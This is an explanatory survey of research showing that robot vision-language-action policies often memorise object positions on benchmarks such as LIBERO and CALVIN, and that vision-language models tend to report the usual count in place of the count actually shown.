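Engineers usually build a VLA by taking a vision-language model, already trained on images and text, and training it on robot demonstrations. Researchers trained OpenVLA, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on more than 970,000 recorded robot trajectories before tuning it for particular tasks. It divides each dimension of a movement into 256 intervals and predicts an interval the way a language model predicts the next word. π0 and its successor π0.5, from Physical Intelligence, instead start with random numbers and gradually turn them into a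 short sequence of movements.

All of these models learn by imitating the demonstrations. If the bottle stands in the same place in every demonstration, the network can match the demonstrator without finding the bottle in the image.

### What LIBERO holds fixed

Researchers mostly compare VLAs on LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes LIBERO's four suites. The Spatial suite varies the layout but keeps the same objects, the Object suite varies the objects in a fixed layout, and the Goal suite varies only the goal. The Long suite combines all three kinds of variation in tasks with several stages. Each suite has ten tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task.

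Each LIBERO task has the same instruction, objects, background and success criterion in testing as in training. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by so little that one memorised position may be close enough for every test of a task. *APT* (2026), which presents a training method for VLAs, therefore describes LIBERO as a test of performance within the training distribution, not of generalisation.

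The target's position is thus an environment constant within each task, although it can differ between tasks. A policy could store one position per task and use the images or the instruction only to identify the task. The two-weight policy would do this with w = 0 and a separate bias b for each task. Such a policy might solve well over 90% of LIBERO episodes, as the best models do.

### Moving, replacing and removing the target

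In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed these scenes one fact at a time. In the salad dressing task, they put alphabet soup where the dressing should have been, and the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot. When they moved the dressing, even slightly, the arm went towards the old position.

These counterfactual tests are more informative than a low score. An arm that saw the bottle but had never learned to reach that part of the table might fumble near the new position, whereas these arms went to the old one. However, Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with example episodes and do not count how often it happened.

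The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the target had moved more than 0.2 "units", and that of π0.5 did so beyond about 0.4. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, worked out from the released files that 0.1 units is 7 centimetres, so these limits are 14 and about 28 centimetres.

Singh and Kanjilal also tested π0.5 again in the Object suite, with 200 episodes at each distance. It solved every episode with the target in its usual place. With the target moved along one axis of the table, it solved 91% at 7 centimetres, 60% at 14, 40% at 21, 11% at 28 and none at 35. (At 35 centimetres, the target was out of the arm's reach in half the tasks, but π0.5 failed in the other half too.)

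An arm that only repeated a stored movement would probably miss a small grocery item 7 centimetres from its usual place, so π0.5 must take some account of where the target is. It does worse the farther the target is from its usual place, as did the maze agent, which often went to the cheese when it was near the corner.

The main position test in LIBERO-PRO is harsher. It swaps the positions of an object in the task and another object, so an arm that goes to the old position may find the wrong object there. The table gives the percentage of episodes that earlier models solved, which Singh and Kanjilal took from the benchmark's leaderboard.

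| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 20 | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| MolmoAct | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| NORA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X-VLA | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the Goal suite, π0.5 reached 38% while OpenVLA and π0 scored zero, a difference that Zhou and colleagues point out was not visible in the standard scores. LIBERO-PRO's total can obscure it too, because it also counts tests that change only the objects' appearance or the wording of the instruction. OpenVLA's total is 52%, even though it never succeeded when objects traded places.

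### Distractors and displaced targets

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change: layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. The table shows the percentage of episodes that five of the models solved under three of these changes.

| Model | Original scenes | Camera moved | Arm starts in a new pose | Layout changed |
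|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 |

The layout scores are much higher than those in LIBERO-PRO's swap test, partly because they mix two kinds of change. In some scenes, Fei and colleagues only added distractors (objects the task doesn't involve). In others, they moved or turned the target. When they separated the two, distractors barely affected five of the models, including π0 and UniVLA, but displaced targets lowered success considerably.

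Fei and colleagues take the first result as a sign that these models focus on the target. But a policy that repeats a stored movement to the target's usual position would also ignore clutter. Moving the target is therefore the more informative test, and from those results they conclude that the models rely on memorised positions.

### Black images and blank instructions

These models depend on camera input, unlike the Brute, which could play Atari without any input from the screen. When Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with a black one, success rates fell almost to zero. When they blacked out only the outside camera and left the wrist camera on, three models still solved 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes.

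The models' failure on black images doesn't show what they use their cameras for. A policy that needed the image only to recognise the task would also fail, and so might any network that was never trained on black images.

The instruction often matters less. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as with the original one in the Object suite and got much worse only in the Long suite. Fei and colleagues then named a different object in the instruction and changed the criterion for success to match. The success rate fell nearly to zero, and the arm usually carried out the original task. When asked for the butter, for example, it put the alphabet soup in the basket.

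A policy needs the instruction less when the scene reveals the task. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a single generic command, such as "do something". In the Object suite, where the objects on the table differ between tasks, π0 still solved 43.4% of episodes and π0.5 solved 56.2%. In the Goal suite, where the objects and layout are always the same, they solved 2.2% and 10.8%. Picking one of the ten goals at random would succeed about 10% of the time.

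Some tests also overstate how much models ignore instructions. LIBERO-PRO includes tasks with a new goal, but Singh and Kanjilal found that the usual evaluation programs still give the policy the old instruction. They cite an independent re-evaluation in which π0.5's score on these tasks rose from 4% to 26% once it received the new instruction.

### How a scene could select a stored movement

Most of these results fit a simple explanation: the policy recognises the scene from the images and makes the movement it learned for that scene, without using the target's exact position. Black images would make the scene unrecognisable. A blank instruction would do little harm if the objects on the table already identify the task, and moving the target would not change the movement.

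Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?*, observed something close to this in a version of OpenVLA tuned for the Object suite. They put the target at each of the suite's six object positions with the five distractors present, then removed the distractors and tested those positions again, along with four new ones. They ran each task ten times at each position.

The arm succeeded only when the target was at one of its two training positions, and even then in no more than half of the attempts. It went straight to one of those two positions, apparently at random, whether or not the target was there, and it did not search or correct itself. Removing the distractors made no difference. The arm always failed even at a new position only about 7 centimetres from a trained one, according to the coordinates that Pang and colleagues list.

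OpenVLA solved 98% of the Object episodes in LIBERO-PRO's test with reworded instructions, so it can't be choosing randomly between two positions in LIBERO's standard scenes. Pang and colleagues did not load the saved starting states that LIBERO normally uses, which slightly shifted the objects, the basket and the arm. If that small shift made the choice random, the policy had been relying on details of the picture other than the target.

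Memorised positions cannot fully explain the behaviour of π0.5, which adjusts to small displacements. Even in the weaker models, some failures may have other causes, because moving an object also takes the policy outside its training distribution. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) describes a picking experiment that helps separate memorisation from these other causes. The researchers widened the range of object positions step by step until it covered the whole workspace, and tested held-out pairings of object and location. A policy that has only learned which object belongs where should fail on the new pairings, even if it can pick up objects anywhere. As the title indicates, the policies' movement skills were more robust than their ability to connect the instruction with the right object.

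A new starting point can reveal whether an arm has memorised a destination or only a route, as in the gridworld of Langosco and colleagues. Fei and colleagues ran a similar test by changing the arm's starting pose and leaving the target where it was. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6%, which suggests that it depended on a familiar route. UniVLA did better with a new starting pose than with a new layout, as we would expect if it had memorised destinations.

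An arm that closes its gripper on an empty spot could be relying on either kind of memory. The arm that was asked for butter and delivered soup is a clearer case of goal misgeneralization, because it competently completed the wrong task.

### Displaced objects in 2026

Total scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen since the original comparison, which OpenVLA-OFT led with 69.6%, apart from a version that Fei and colleagues trained on extra data. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6% for π0.5. Two newer models score slightly higher, with 87.8% in *ΔWAM* (2026) and 88.2% in *Beyond Which* (2026).

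These totals are a poor measure of how well a model handles displaced targets. Only 1,525 of the benchmark's 10,030 tasks change the layout, and some of those just add distractors. A model that failed every layout task and solved all the others would still score 84.8%.

The new model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* still has this weakness. It solved 67.3% of the layout tasks, 21.3 points below its score in the original scenes. The paper attributes this to a limited ability to adapt the arm's path to object positions outside the training distribution. *ΔWAM* also acknowledges that its method does not by itself solve large rearrangements.

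*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* introduced LIBERO-Gen, a 2026 benchmark that separates new combinations of familiar elements from changes of domain. The best model in the paper, π0.5, scored 64.0% on new spatial combinations and 21.2% on new task combinations.

Real rooms usually differ from the training scenes in several ways at once, and these changes can compound. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT solved 71.75% of episodes with a changed layout and 39.10% with a new starting pose. With both changes it solved 24.40%, compared with the roughly 28% expected if the two acted independently.

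*LIBERO-X* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) presents a benchmark with five levels, each adding a further change. The table gives the results for π0.5, the best of the five models compared.

| Level | What it adds | Episodes solved by π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small shifts in object positions | 65.2 |
| 2 | Larger shifts | 53.2 |
| 3 | Swapped positions and extra objects | 36.0 |
| 4 | New appearances, unseen objects and lookalikes | 24.1 |
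| 5 | Reworded instructions | 18.0 |

On average, the five models lost 9.8 points between Levels 1 and 2 and 12.7 points between Levels 2 and 3, the largest drop. Some failures here were due to the time limit rather than memorised positions, because the arm had only 1.1 times as long as a person took on average. Success rose with longer limits, up to about 1.3 times the human average.

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulation. *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations* includes tests on a real FR5 arm, in which a more robust training method improved on π0 by 65.6% with only 25 demonstrations. Those tests used four kinds of disturbance but did not specifically measure the effect of moving the target, so it is still unclear how often real arms reach for an object's old position.

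### What helps

A wrist camera helps with some changes, but only a little with displaced objects. After Fei and colleagues moved the outside camera, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a wrist camera solved 59.7% of episodes, while the version without a wrist camera solved 16.8%. In changed layouts, the difference was only about five percentage points. A wrist camera probably shows the target well only once the arm is close, which is too late if the arm has set off for the wrong place.

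More varied training data also helps, but it has to vary the fact that the policy would otherwise memorise. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 additional trajectories with new camera angles, lighting, backgrounds, wording, noise and distractors. Its total score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while its layout score rose less, from 68.7% to 77.6%.

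Fei and colleagues produced those extra trajectories by replaying the original movements in altered scenes and keeping the successful ones. None had a displaced target, because the automatic method could not reliably generate trajectories for new target positions. A policy could therefore learn from all this data and still store the target's position in its weights.

Wang and colleagues instead collected new demonstrations from people controlling the simulated arm through a virtual-reality headset. The 2,520 demonstrations cover 600 tasks in 100 scenes, and each scene serves several tasks, so the scene alone doesn't determine the movement. After training on them, OpenVLA-OFT solved 29.0% of Level 1, compared with 0.9% after training on the much larger LIBERO-Plus set. Wang and colleagues credit the variety of movements. But the new demonstrations also came from scenes much like those in the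 test, and the model trained on LIBERO-Plus had never seen such scenes, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of variety.

Another approach is to find where a policy fails and collect demonstrations there. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models*, An, He and colleagues (2026) left the target in place and moved a single distractor around the table. Five policies failed in 15% to 58% of episodes, depending on the policy and the benchmark. The failures clustered in particular regions, which an average over the whole table can hide.

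An and colleagues divided the table into 49 cells, ran the policy 20 times with the distractor in each cell, and picked the seven cells with the strongest evidence of extra failures. People then demonstrated the task with the distractor in those cells, and the researchers trained a small set of added weights on the new demonstrations. Overall failure rates fell by 40% to 85%. On LIBERO, for example, π0's failure rate fell from 27% to 4% and π0.5's from 31% to 16%. A second round lowered π0.5's rate to 8%, but after a third it was 10%.

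The target never moved in these demonstrations, so they can teach a policy to cope with clutter but not to find a displaced target. The experiments also did not compare these demonstrations with the same number of new ones from elsewhere on the table, so part of the gain may come from more data. The same search could be run with a displaced target, although the demonstrator would have to show a new path for each position.

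Singh and Kanjilal generated such paths automatically. They cut each human demonstration into phases, such as approaching an object or placing it, and recorded the gripper's position relative to the object in each phase. They then moved the object and shifted the gripper's path with it. For example, if the gripper was at 12 centimetres along one axis when the bottle was at 10, it moves to 32 when the bottle is at 30. They checked each new path in a simulator and kept 132,610 successful ones for training. Almost none had the objects in their original places, so a single memorised position would rarely have been right.

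The RageVLA model also receives a list of the objects and their positions, which a separate part of the system estimates from the camera image with a typical error of less than 3 millimetres. In LIBERO-PRO's swap test, the smaller of its two versions solved 53% of episodes in the Spatial suite, 94% in Object, 36% in Goal and 51% in Long. It beat π0.5 in every suite except Goal. When the target was 28 centimetres from its usual place, it solved 86.5% of episodes if the shift was along one axis of the table, but only 49.5% if it was along the other.

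A counterfactual test showed that RageVLA uses the list. Singh and Kanjilal gave each object on the list another object's position and left the camera images unchanged. In the original layouts, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, although a memorised movement would have worked there. When they removed the list, success in those layouts stayed at 96.5%, but this result doesn't show whether the policy found the target in the images or relied on memory. In the swapped layouts, removing the list lowered success to 69%, so the policy could still locate many displaced targets without it.

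Singh and Kanjilal did not test the new data and the object list separately, so we don't know how much each contributed. The system learned to locate objects from exact labels that a simulator provides, and a real robot would need another source of labels.

A program can avoid the problem by looking up the object's position every time it runs. Singh and Kanjilal describe ASPIRE, a system in which a large language model writes and debugs such programs for each task, using tools for perception and motion planning. Its reported success rate on LIBERO-PRO's position changes is high, and close to 100% with its strongest language model. ASPIRE uses depth measurements and its own test layouts, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of VLAs. In one comparison, the two most successful language models took about an hour and cost $12 to $18 to write the program for a single task.

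## Robot benchmarks whose test positions can be looked up

A robot arm that fails after someone moves an object may have memorised the old position, or it may have looked for the object but never learned to reach that part of the table. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) raise this ambiguity as an objection to LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus. Both benchmarks change the scenes in ways that the training data never covered, so the lower scores could reflect weak generalisation rather than memorisation.

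The objection is weaker for the cases where the robot arm went to the old position, but it applies to success rates, which make up most of the evidence.

Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the test only within the range of the training data. For example, if blocks could start anywhere in a region during training but always start in the same positions in the official test, the researchers move them elsewhere in that region. A policy that learned from the whole region should do about as well there, so a drop suggests that the official score depended on the test's particular positions.

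### Moving objects within the training range

CALVIN is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out chains of five instructions at a table with blocks. The score is the average number of instructions completed per chain. Policies are usually trained at three tables and tested at a fourth. The blocks' positions and angles vary during training, but the official test fixes them. Jiang and colleagues drew new positions and angles from the training range and kept the same 1,000 chains.

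| Policy | Tasks completed, official positions | Tasks completed, new positions | Loss | Full chains completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.165 | 3.138 | 25% | 70.9% → 45.9% |
| GR-1 | 3.244 | 2.495 | 23% | 43.1% → 29.6% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.367 | 1.869 | 21% | 20.9% → 14.5% |

The averages fell by 1.03, 0.75 and 0.50 tasks. According to the paper, later policies lost more, but all three lost nearly the same proportion of their scores.

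The cause of the drop is less clear. The blocks moved around during training, so the policies had no fixed block positions to memorise as the two-weight policy memorised its goal. Researchers may have caused the overfitting by choosing designs and settings by their official scores. The official positions may also be easier than the average position in the range. Testing a controller that is given the true block positions on both sets would help to settle this.

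The second benchmark, SimplerEnv, recreates real robot set-ups in simulation. Policies usually train on BridgeData V2, a set of demonstrations recorded on a real WidowX arm. In one task, the arm has to put a green block on a yellow one, starting from one of 24 fixed arrangements. Jiang and colleagues reversed the instruction, raised the blocks by placing them on other blocks, or drew new positions for the blocks and the arm. The table shows the percentage of 288 episodes that each policy solved.

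| Test | CogACT-Base | InternVLA-M1 | Dexbotic | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official test | 20.8 | 25.3 | 44.8 | 59.7 |
| Yellow on green | 9.7 | 16.0 | 47.6 | 53.1 |
| New positions | 10.8 | 16.0 | 38.9 | 55.6 |
| Blocks raised | 22.2 | 20.8 | 27.4 | 31.3 |

The two weaker policies got worse when the instruction or the positions changed. The two stronger ones got only slightly worse with those changes, possibly by chance, but did much worse when the blocks were raised.

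The evidence that these changes stay within the training range is weaker here than for CALVIN. The 53,192 demonstrations include 41 with instructions to put green on yellow and 30 with instructions to put yellow on green, so the reversed instruction is about as common in training as the original. For the raised blocks, the evidence is that words such as "tower" appear in hundreds of demonstrations, which doesn't show how often the arm had to pick up a block at the raised height.

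### Why a policy might assume that blocks sit on the table

SimplerEnv has a single fixed camera, which makes a block's depth and height hard to recover. If the camera is 50 cm above the table, a block on the table 40 cm away horizontally appears at the same point in the image as a block 5 cm higher and 36 cm away, because both are on the same line of sight.

A policy that has memorised the table's height and assumes every block is on the table can locate a block from its position in the image alone. If the block is raised, the policy will reach 4 cm too far and 5 cm too low. The raised block looks about 11% larger in the image, but a policy that rarely encounters raised blocks gains little from learning to use this difference.

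Jiang and colleagues suggest that having a single camera may force policies to make this assumption, but they say only that the results are consistent with this explanation. It doesn't predict that the two weaker policies' scores would barely change when the blocks were raised, as happened, although those scores were already low. Adding a second camera would test the explanation more directly.

### New starting states in LIBERO

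LIBERO is the most important of these benchmarks to check, because 79 papers reported results on it in March 2026 alone. Jiang and colleagues generated new starting states with the same generator as the official ones and ran three policies 10,000 times each. Success rates changed by less than a percentage point, with π0.5, for example, going from 97.6% to 97.4%.

These policies had therefore not memorised the starting states in the official files. But the paper doesn't report how far apart the new positions were. If they were as close together as the official ones, a policy that stored one position per task would have passed too.

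### A test policy that cannot read

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether a high score requires the abilities it is taken to show. They built a test policy with about 90 million parameters, which combines the DINOv2 image encoder with a small network that outputs movements. It has no language encoder and no large-scale training on robot data. Because LIBERO draws its instructions from a fixed list, the policy can receive a task number and look up a set of learned values for that task.

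The table compares the test policy with the best reported results, excluding those from models tuned with reinforcement learning. RoboCasa has kitchen tasks in generated scenes, and RoboTwin 2.0 has two-armed tasks in widely varied scenes.

| Benchmark | Test policy | Best reported |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO, Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO, Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
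| LIBERO, Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, three versions | 3.12 to 3.87 tasks | 4.52 to 4.80 tasks |
| RoboTwin 2.0, plain scenes | 60.4% | 95.8% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 59.4% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv | 0.0% | 97.9% |

The LIBERO average of 97.6% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers saved the policy at several points in training and kept the copy that did best on the test itself. The final copy averages 95.1%. LIBERO has no separate validation set, so anyone who submits a result can choose a copy the same way.

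The policy for SimplerEnv did read the instructions, because the training data there don't draw them from a short list, but it still solved nothing. Jiang and colleagues got a high score another way, with a separate policy of only 22 million parameters for each task. They recorded 120 scripted demonstrations per task in the simulator, with the objects at most about 2.5 millimetres from the official test positions along each axis. These policies solved 91 of 96 episodes. The reported result for X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion parameters and much broader training, was 92.

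A benchmark can have a shortcut even if a test policy fails on it. The first policy scored zero on SimplerEnv, but the benchmark doesn't limit training data, and training beside the test positions was enough to exploit a shortcut.

### How small a policy can be and still solve LIBERO

In *MINERVA*, Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa (2026) shrank a policy until it could no longer solve LIBERO. The policy learns to process images from scratch and receives one of 40 task numbers instead of an instruction.

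With 0.54 million parameters, the policy solved 95.1% of 2,000 episodes. A version of π0.5 with 4.1 billion parameters has a reported score of 97.5%. Scores hardly changed between 10 million and 1 million parameters, but fell to 88.6% at 0.24 million and 68.3% at 0.09 million. They fell first on the long tasks. At 0.24 million parameters, the policy still solved 95.2% of the Spatial suite but only 73.0% of the Long suite.

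Sendai and colleagues then gave a 0.99-million-parameter version the wrong task numbers without changing its weights, and success fell from 96.75% to 6.5%. In another test, they gave every task in a suite the number of the suite's first task. The policy then solved about 10% of episodes in Spatial, Goal and Long, as we would expect if it always carried out that first task. It did better in Object, where the groceries on the table also help to identify the task.

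The policy does use its cameras, although the paper calls this memorisation. In a larger set of 90 LIBERO tasks, some have the same instruction and therefore the same number. The policy solved 93.6% of these and 95.1% of the others, so it presumably told tasks with the same number apart by sight. On a sample of LIBERO-Plus tasks, the 0.54-million-parameter version solved half of those with changed layouts, a higher share than Fei and colleagues had reported for OpenVLA, which is about 13,000 times larger. However, changes in lighting reduced the small policy's success rate to 1.1%.

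### What a test policy proves

Jiang and colleagues compare LIBERO to a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answer key. Passing such a test isn't evidence that someone can drive, although some people who pass drive well. Similarly, the two test policies show that a policy can score 95% on LIBERO without understanding language, without large-scale robot training and with very few parameters. Other policies with the same score may still understand language.

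A small policy does not necessarily memorise. The RageVLA policy that Singh and Kanjilal trained on varied layouts has only 0.21 billion parameters, and it follows displaced objects much better than π0.5 does.

Both test policies also see the table, so they could be finding the objects in the images. Their scores show that LIBERO doesn't require reading, but not that a policy can succeed without seeing where the objects are. Testing that requires a controller with no cameras.

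### Placement radius

Allada, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, measure how predictable an object's position is without training any policy. The placement radius of an object in a task is the radius of the smallest circle that contains all its starting positions in the benchmark's files:

R = min_c max_s ‖x(s) − c‖

Here x(s) is the object's position on the table in starting state s, and c is a fixed point. The best choice of c is the centre of the circle. For example, if the object always starts at one of two points 2 cm apart, the best c is halfway between them, and an arm that always reaches for c is off by R = 1 cm.

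Some stored position lies within a distance δ of every starting position exactly when R ≤ δ. Whether that position is accurate enough for a grasp depends on how much error the arm can tolerate.

Each task file in LIBERO's Object suite specifies a 5 by 5 cm region for the target. If the targets filled that region, R would be about 3.5 cm. But in six of the ten tasks, the target is at the same point in all 50 starting states, so R is practically zero. In the other four, R is between 0.60 and 1.17 cm. The other three suites do use the regions in their task files, and their average radii range from 1.48 to 3.10 cm.

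A policy needs only two stored positions for the whole Object suite, because the ten targets occupy just two places on the table, 22.1 cm apart, with five tasks at each. These are presumably the two places the arm kept returning to in Pang and colleagues' experiment.

Allada and colleagues tested whether a controller could exploit this on the task of putting alphabet soup in a basket. Their lookup controller receives the task number but no image or instruction. It looks up the average positions of the soup and the basket and passes them to a hand-written program that picks up the soup and places it in the basket. The researchers ran it on the official starting states and on new ones with the soup anywhere in the specified region. For comparison, they ran the same program with the true positions.

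| Information given to the program | Official states | Soup anywhere in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Stored average positions | 25 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| True positions at the start | 10 of 10 | 30 of 30 |

The comparison with the true positions rules out the possibility that the new states were simply harder for this program. The CALVIN experiment has no such comparison.

Ten successes out of 30 is about what we would expect if the arm tolerates an error of 1.6 cm, since a circle of that radius covers a third of the region. This roughly agrees with an experiment on another task in which the researchers shifted the grasp point. The controller succeeded in all ten attempts with no shift, nine at 1 cm, five at 2 cm and none at 4 cm. The paper doesn't derive a general tolerance from so few attempts.

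Allada and colleagues acknowledge that their result comes from one task and one controller, and that they generated the new states themselves. They also don't show that any trained policy exploits the fixed positions. They tried a version in which a trained network predicted the positions, and its successes fell from 19 to 13 out of 30. But that drop could be due to chance or, as in the objection to LIBERO-PRO, to unfamiliar positions.

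### Whether trained policies use stored positions

Later experiments in *ManipScope* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provide some of the missing evidence. They tested two VLAs, π0.5 and StarVLA, on the Object suite, changing only the object named in the instruction and leaving every object where it was.

Both policies nearly always took the named object when it stood in the other of the two target places. When it stood anywhere else, π0.5 moved it first in 49 of 400 runs, and StarVLA never did. In 295 runs with π0.5 and 391 with StarVLA, the arm instead went to where the named object stands in its own training task, though something else now stood there. Choosing between the two target places at random would have sent it there in about 200. The policies seem to have used the object's name to look up a stored position.

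Li and colleagues did not decide to count these runs until they had seen the results. They also point out that no demonstration shows the arm grasping anything at the remaining places, so the policies may not have learned to grasp there. That could explain why the policies failed to take the named object, but not why they so often went to its old place rather than the other target place.

A policy can also memorise an object's position while still seeing the object. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the positions of the target and another object in five tasks from the Object suite. Five of six policies almost always closed the gripper at the target's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved target in 42 of 200 episodes.

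In π0.5, the instruction can affect the movement directly or through the parts of the network that process the image. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route in turn. They excluded cases where the target had moved to another task's training place, which lowered the original count of successes from 42 to 29. Blocking the route through the image reduced this count to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

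With the objects in their usual places, π0.5 still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes without the direct route. In those scenes, both routes lead to the same place, so training does little to favour one over the other. Likewise, the weights w and b in the two-weight policy both contribute to the right answer until the goal moves.

### When the positions vary but something else is fixed

Wider placement removes this shortcut but can leave others. In the block tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, each block can start anywhere in a region of 56 by 13 cm, so a single stored position would be of little use. Li and colleagues took six policies that could reliably do two of these tasks and told them, in the original training scenes, to pick up the blue block. Five of the six never moved the blue block first in their combined 100 runs, and moved the red one first in 99 of them.

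The program that generated the demonstrations always handles the red block first in these tasks. Each task also has only one goal, and its instructions differ only in wording, so the policies never needed the colour to decide which block to pick up. The placement radius would not reveal this, because it measures only how much the positions vary.

Not every policy trained on demonstrations with the same scripted order learned the habit. The sixth, π0.5, moved the blue block first in 15 of 20 runs, although it was less reliable than the others at the original tasks.

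A benchmark can make the instruction matter by varying the objects as well as their positions. The benchmark in *MESA* (2026) does this, and π0.5 did much worse on it when researchers replaced the instructions with random ones. *DeRail* (2026) describes a CALVIN-based test that places blocks anywhere on the usable part of the table, which is the same area the training demonstrations cover.

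## Vision-language models that count what is usual instead of what is shown

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in words. It too can memorise a constant, in this case a regularity of the world. Nearly every dog in the training data has four legs, and nearly every Adidas logo has three stripes. A model can therefore answer how many legs a dog has by recognising the dog and recalling the number instead of counting, but this gives the wrong answer when the picture shows a dog with five legs.

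### Answering from the question alone

Early models for visual question answering, the task of answering written questions about images, often ignored the image and relied on the question, whereas some of the robot policies described earlier ignored the instruction and acted on the scene. In *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2017), Goyal, Khot and colleagues pointed out that "2" was the right answer to 39% of the questions beginning with "How many" in a leading dataset. A question-only baseline, a model that never receives the images, can exploit such patterns.

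Goyal and colleagues responded by finding a second, similar image for each question, with a different answer. This made the answers harder to guess but did not remove every pattern. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2018) rearranged the data so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and testing, and existing models did much worse.

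### Five-legged mammals and four-striped logos

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things so that recalling and counting gave different answers. For the animals, they asked the language model o4-mini to list 100 well-known species. An image generator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, drew each one from the side and then added a leg. The researchers checked the results by hand and kept 91 animals (23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals). They had to check because image generators also tend to produce the usual number of parts. When asked for an Audi with five rings, Gemini often drew four.

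They also made the altered logos with image generators, and used programs to make the flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions. The last set was grids in which one cell broke the pattern. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five models correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered images. The table gives their average accuracy in the main test.

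| Subject | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Animals | 2.12 |
| Logos | 6.13 |
| Flags | 9.25 |
| Chess pieces | 26.25 |
| Game boards | 2.26 |
| Optical illusions | 50.87 |
| Patterned grids | 22.44 |
| Average | 17.05 |

The average overstates how well the models did, because the illusions were yes/no questions and about half of those images were unaltered. Without the illusions, the average is 11.4%.

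Overall, 75.70% of the answers were the usual ones. For the animals, 94.14% of the wrong answers were the usual number of legs. A model that just counted badly would also have answered three or six fairly often.

Asking the models to double-check raised accuracy only from 17.05% to 19.75%, and telling them to rely on what was visible raised it to 18.92%. Removing the background raised it to 38.14% and cut the share of usual answers to 35.12%. The errors were also consistent. When Vo and colleagues ran the test five times with o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7, the most frequent answer to a question came up 92.79% of the time on average.

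### The models of 2026

Newer models do far better on this test. Vo and colleagues measured 30.72% for GPT-5. *Seed2.0*, ByteDance's page on its 2026 models, gives 42.8 for GPT-5.4, 80.6 for Seed2.0 Lite and 73.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 16.02% a year earlier. ByteDance doesn't state whether its figures include the extra yes/no questions, such as whether an animal has four legs, but including them would not explain the rise, because the 2025 models got only 25.11% of those right on altered images.

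*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), a later test, found the same problem in other models. It uses 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. Most of the counts are small, to make counting itself easy. People chose the right number for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and they gave the usual count in 77% of their errors on altered pictures.

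Sonnet 5 had the best score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got 47.5% on the altered ones, where the smaller open model Gemma-4-31B got 64.6%. High accuracy on ordinary pictures therefore doesn't show that a model is counting.

These scores come from models with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Turning it on in four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points on average. Alzahrani and colleagues did not test Gemini or Seed2.0, so it is unclear how much of the difference from ByteDance's results comes from the models and how much from the pictures.

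Accuracy also depends on the subject of the image. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 was right about 85.1% of altered industrial images but only 31.5% of altered medical ones. It answered 15.1% of counting questions correctly and gave the answer expected from prior knowledge on 84.5%.

### Taking the image away

Researchers also still use the older test of removing the image. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 52.3% on the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a widely used benchmark of academic questions about images, without seeing the images. The paper recommends training a text-only model on part of a benchmark's questions and testing it on the rest, to find patterns that give the answers away. After the researchers used this method to revise VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions, a trained model's score without images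 fell from 44.7 to 32.0.

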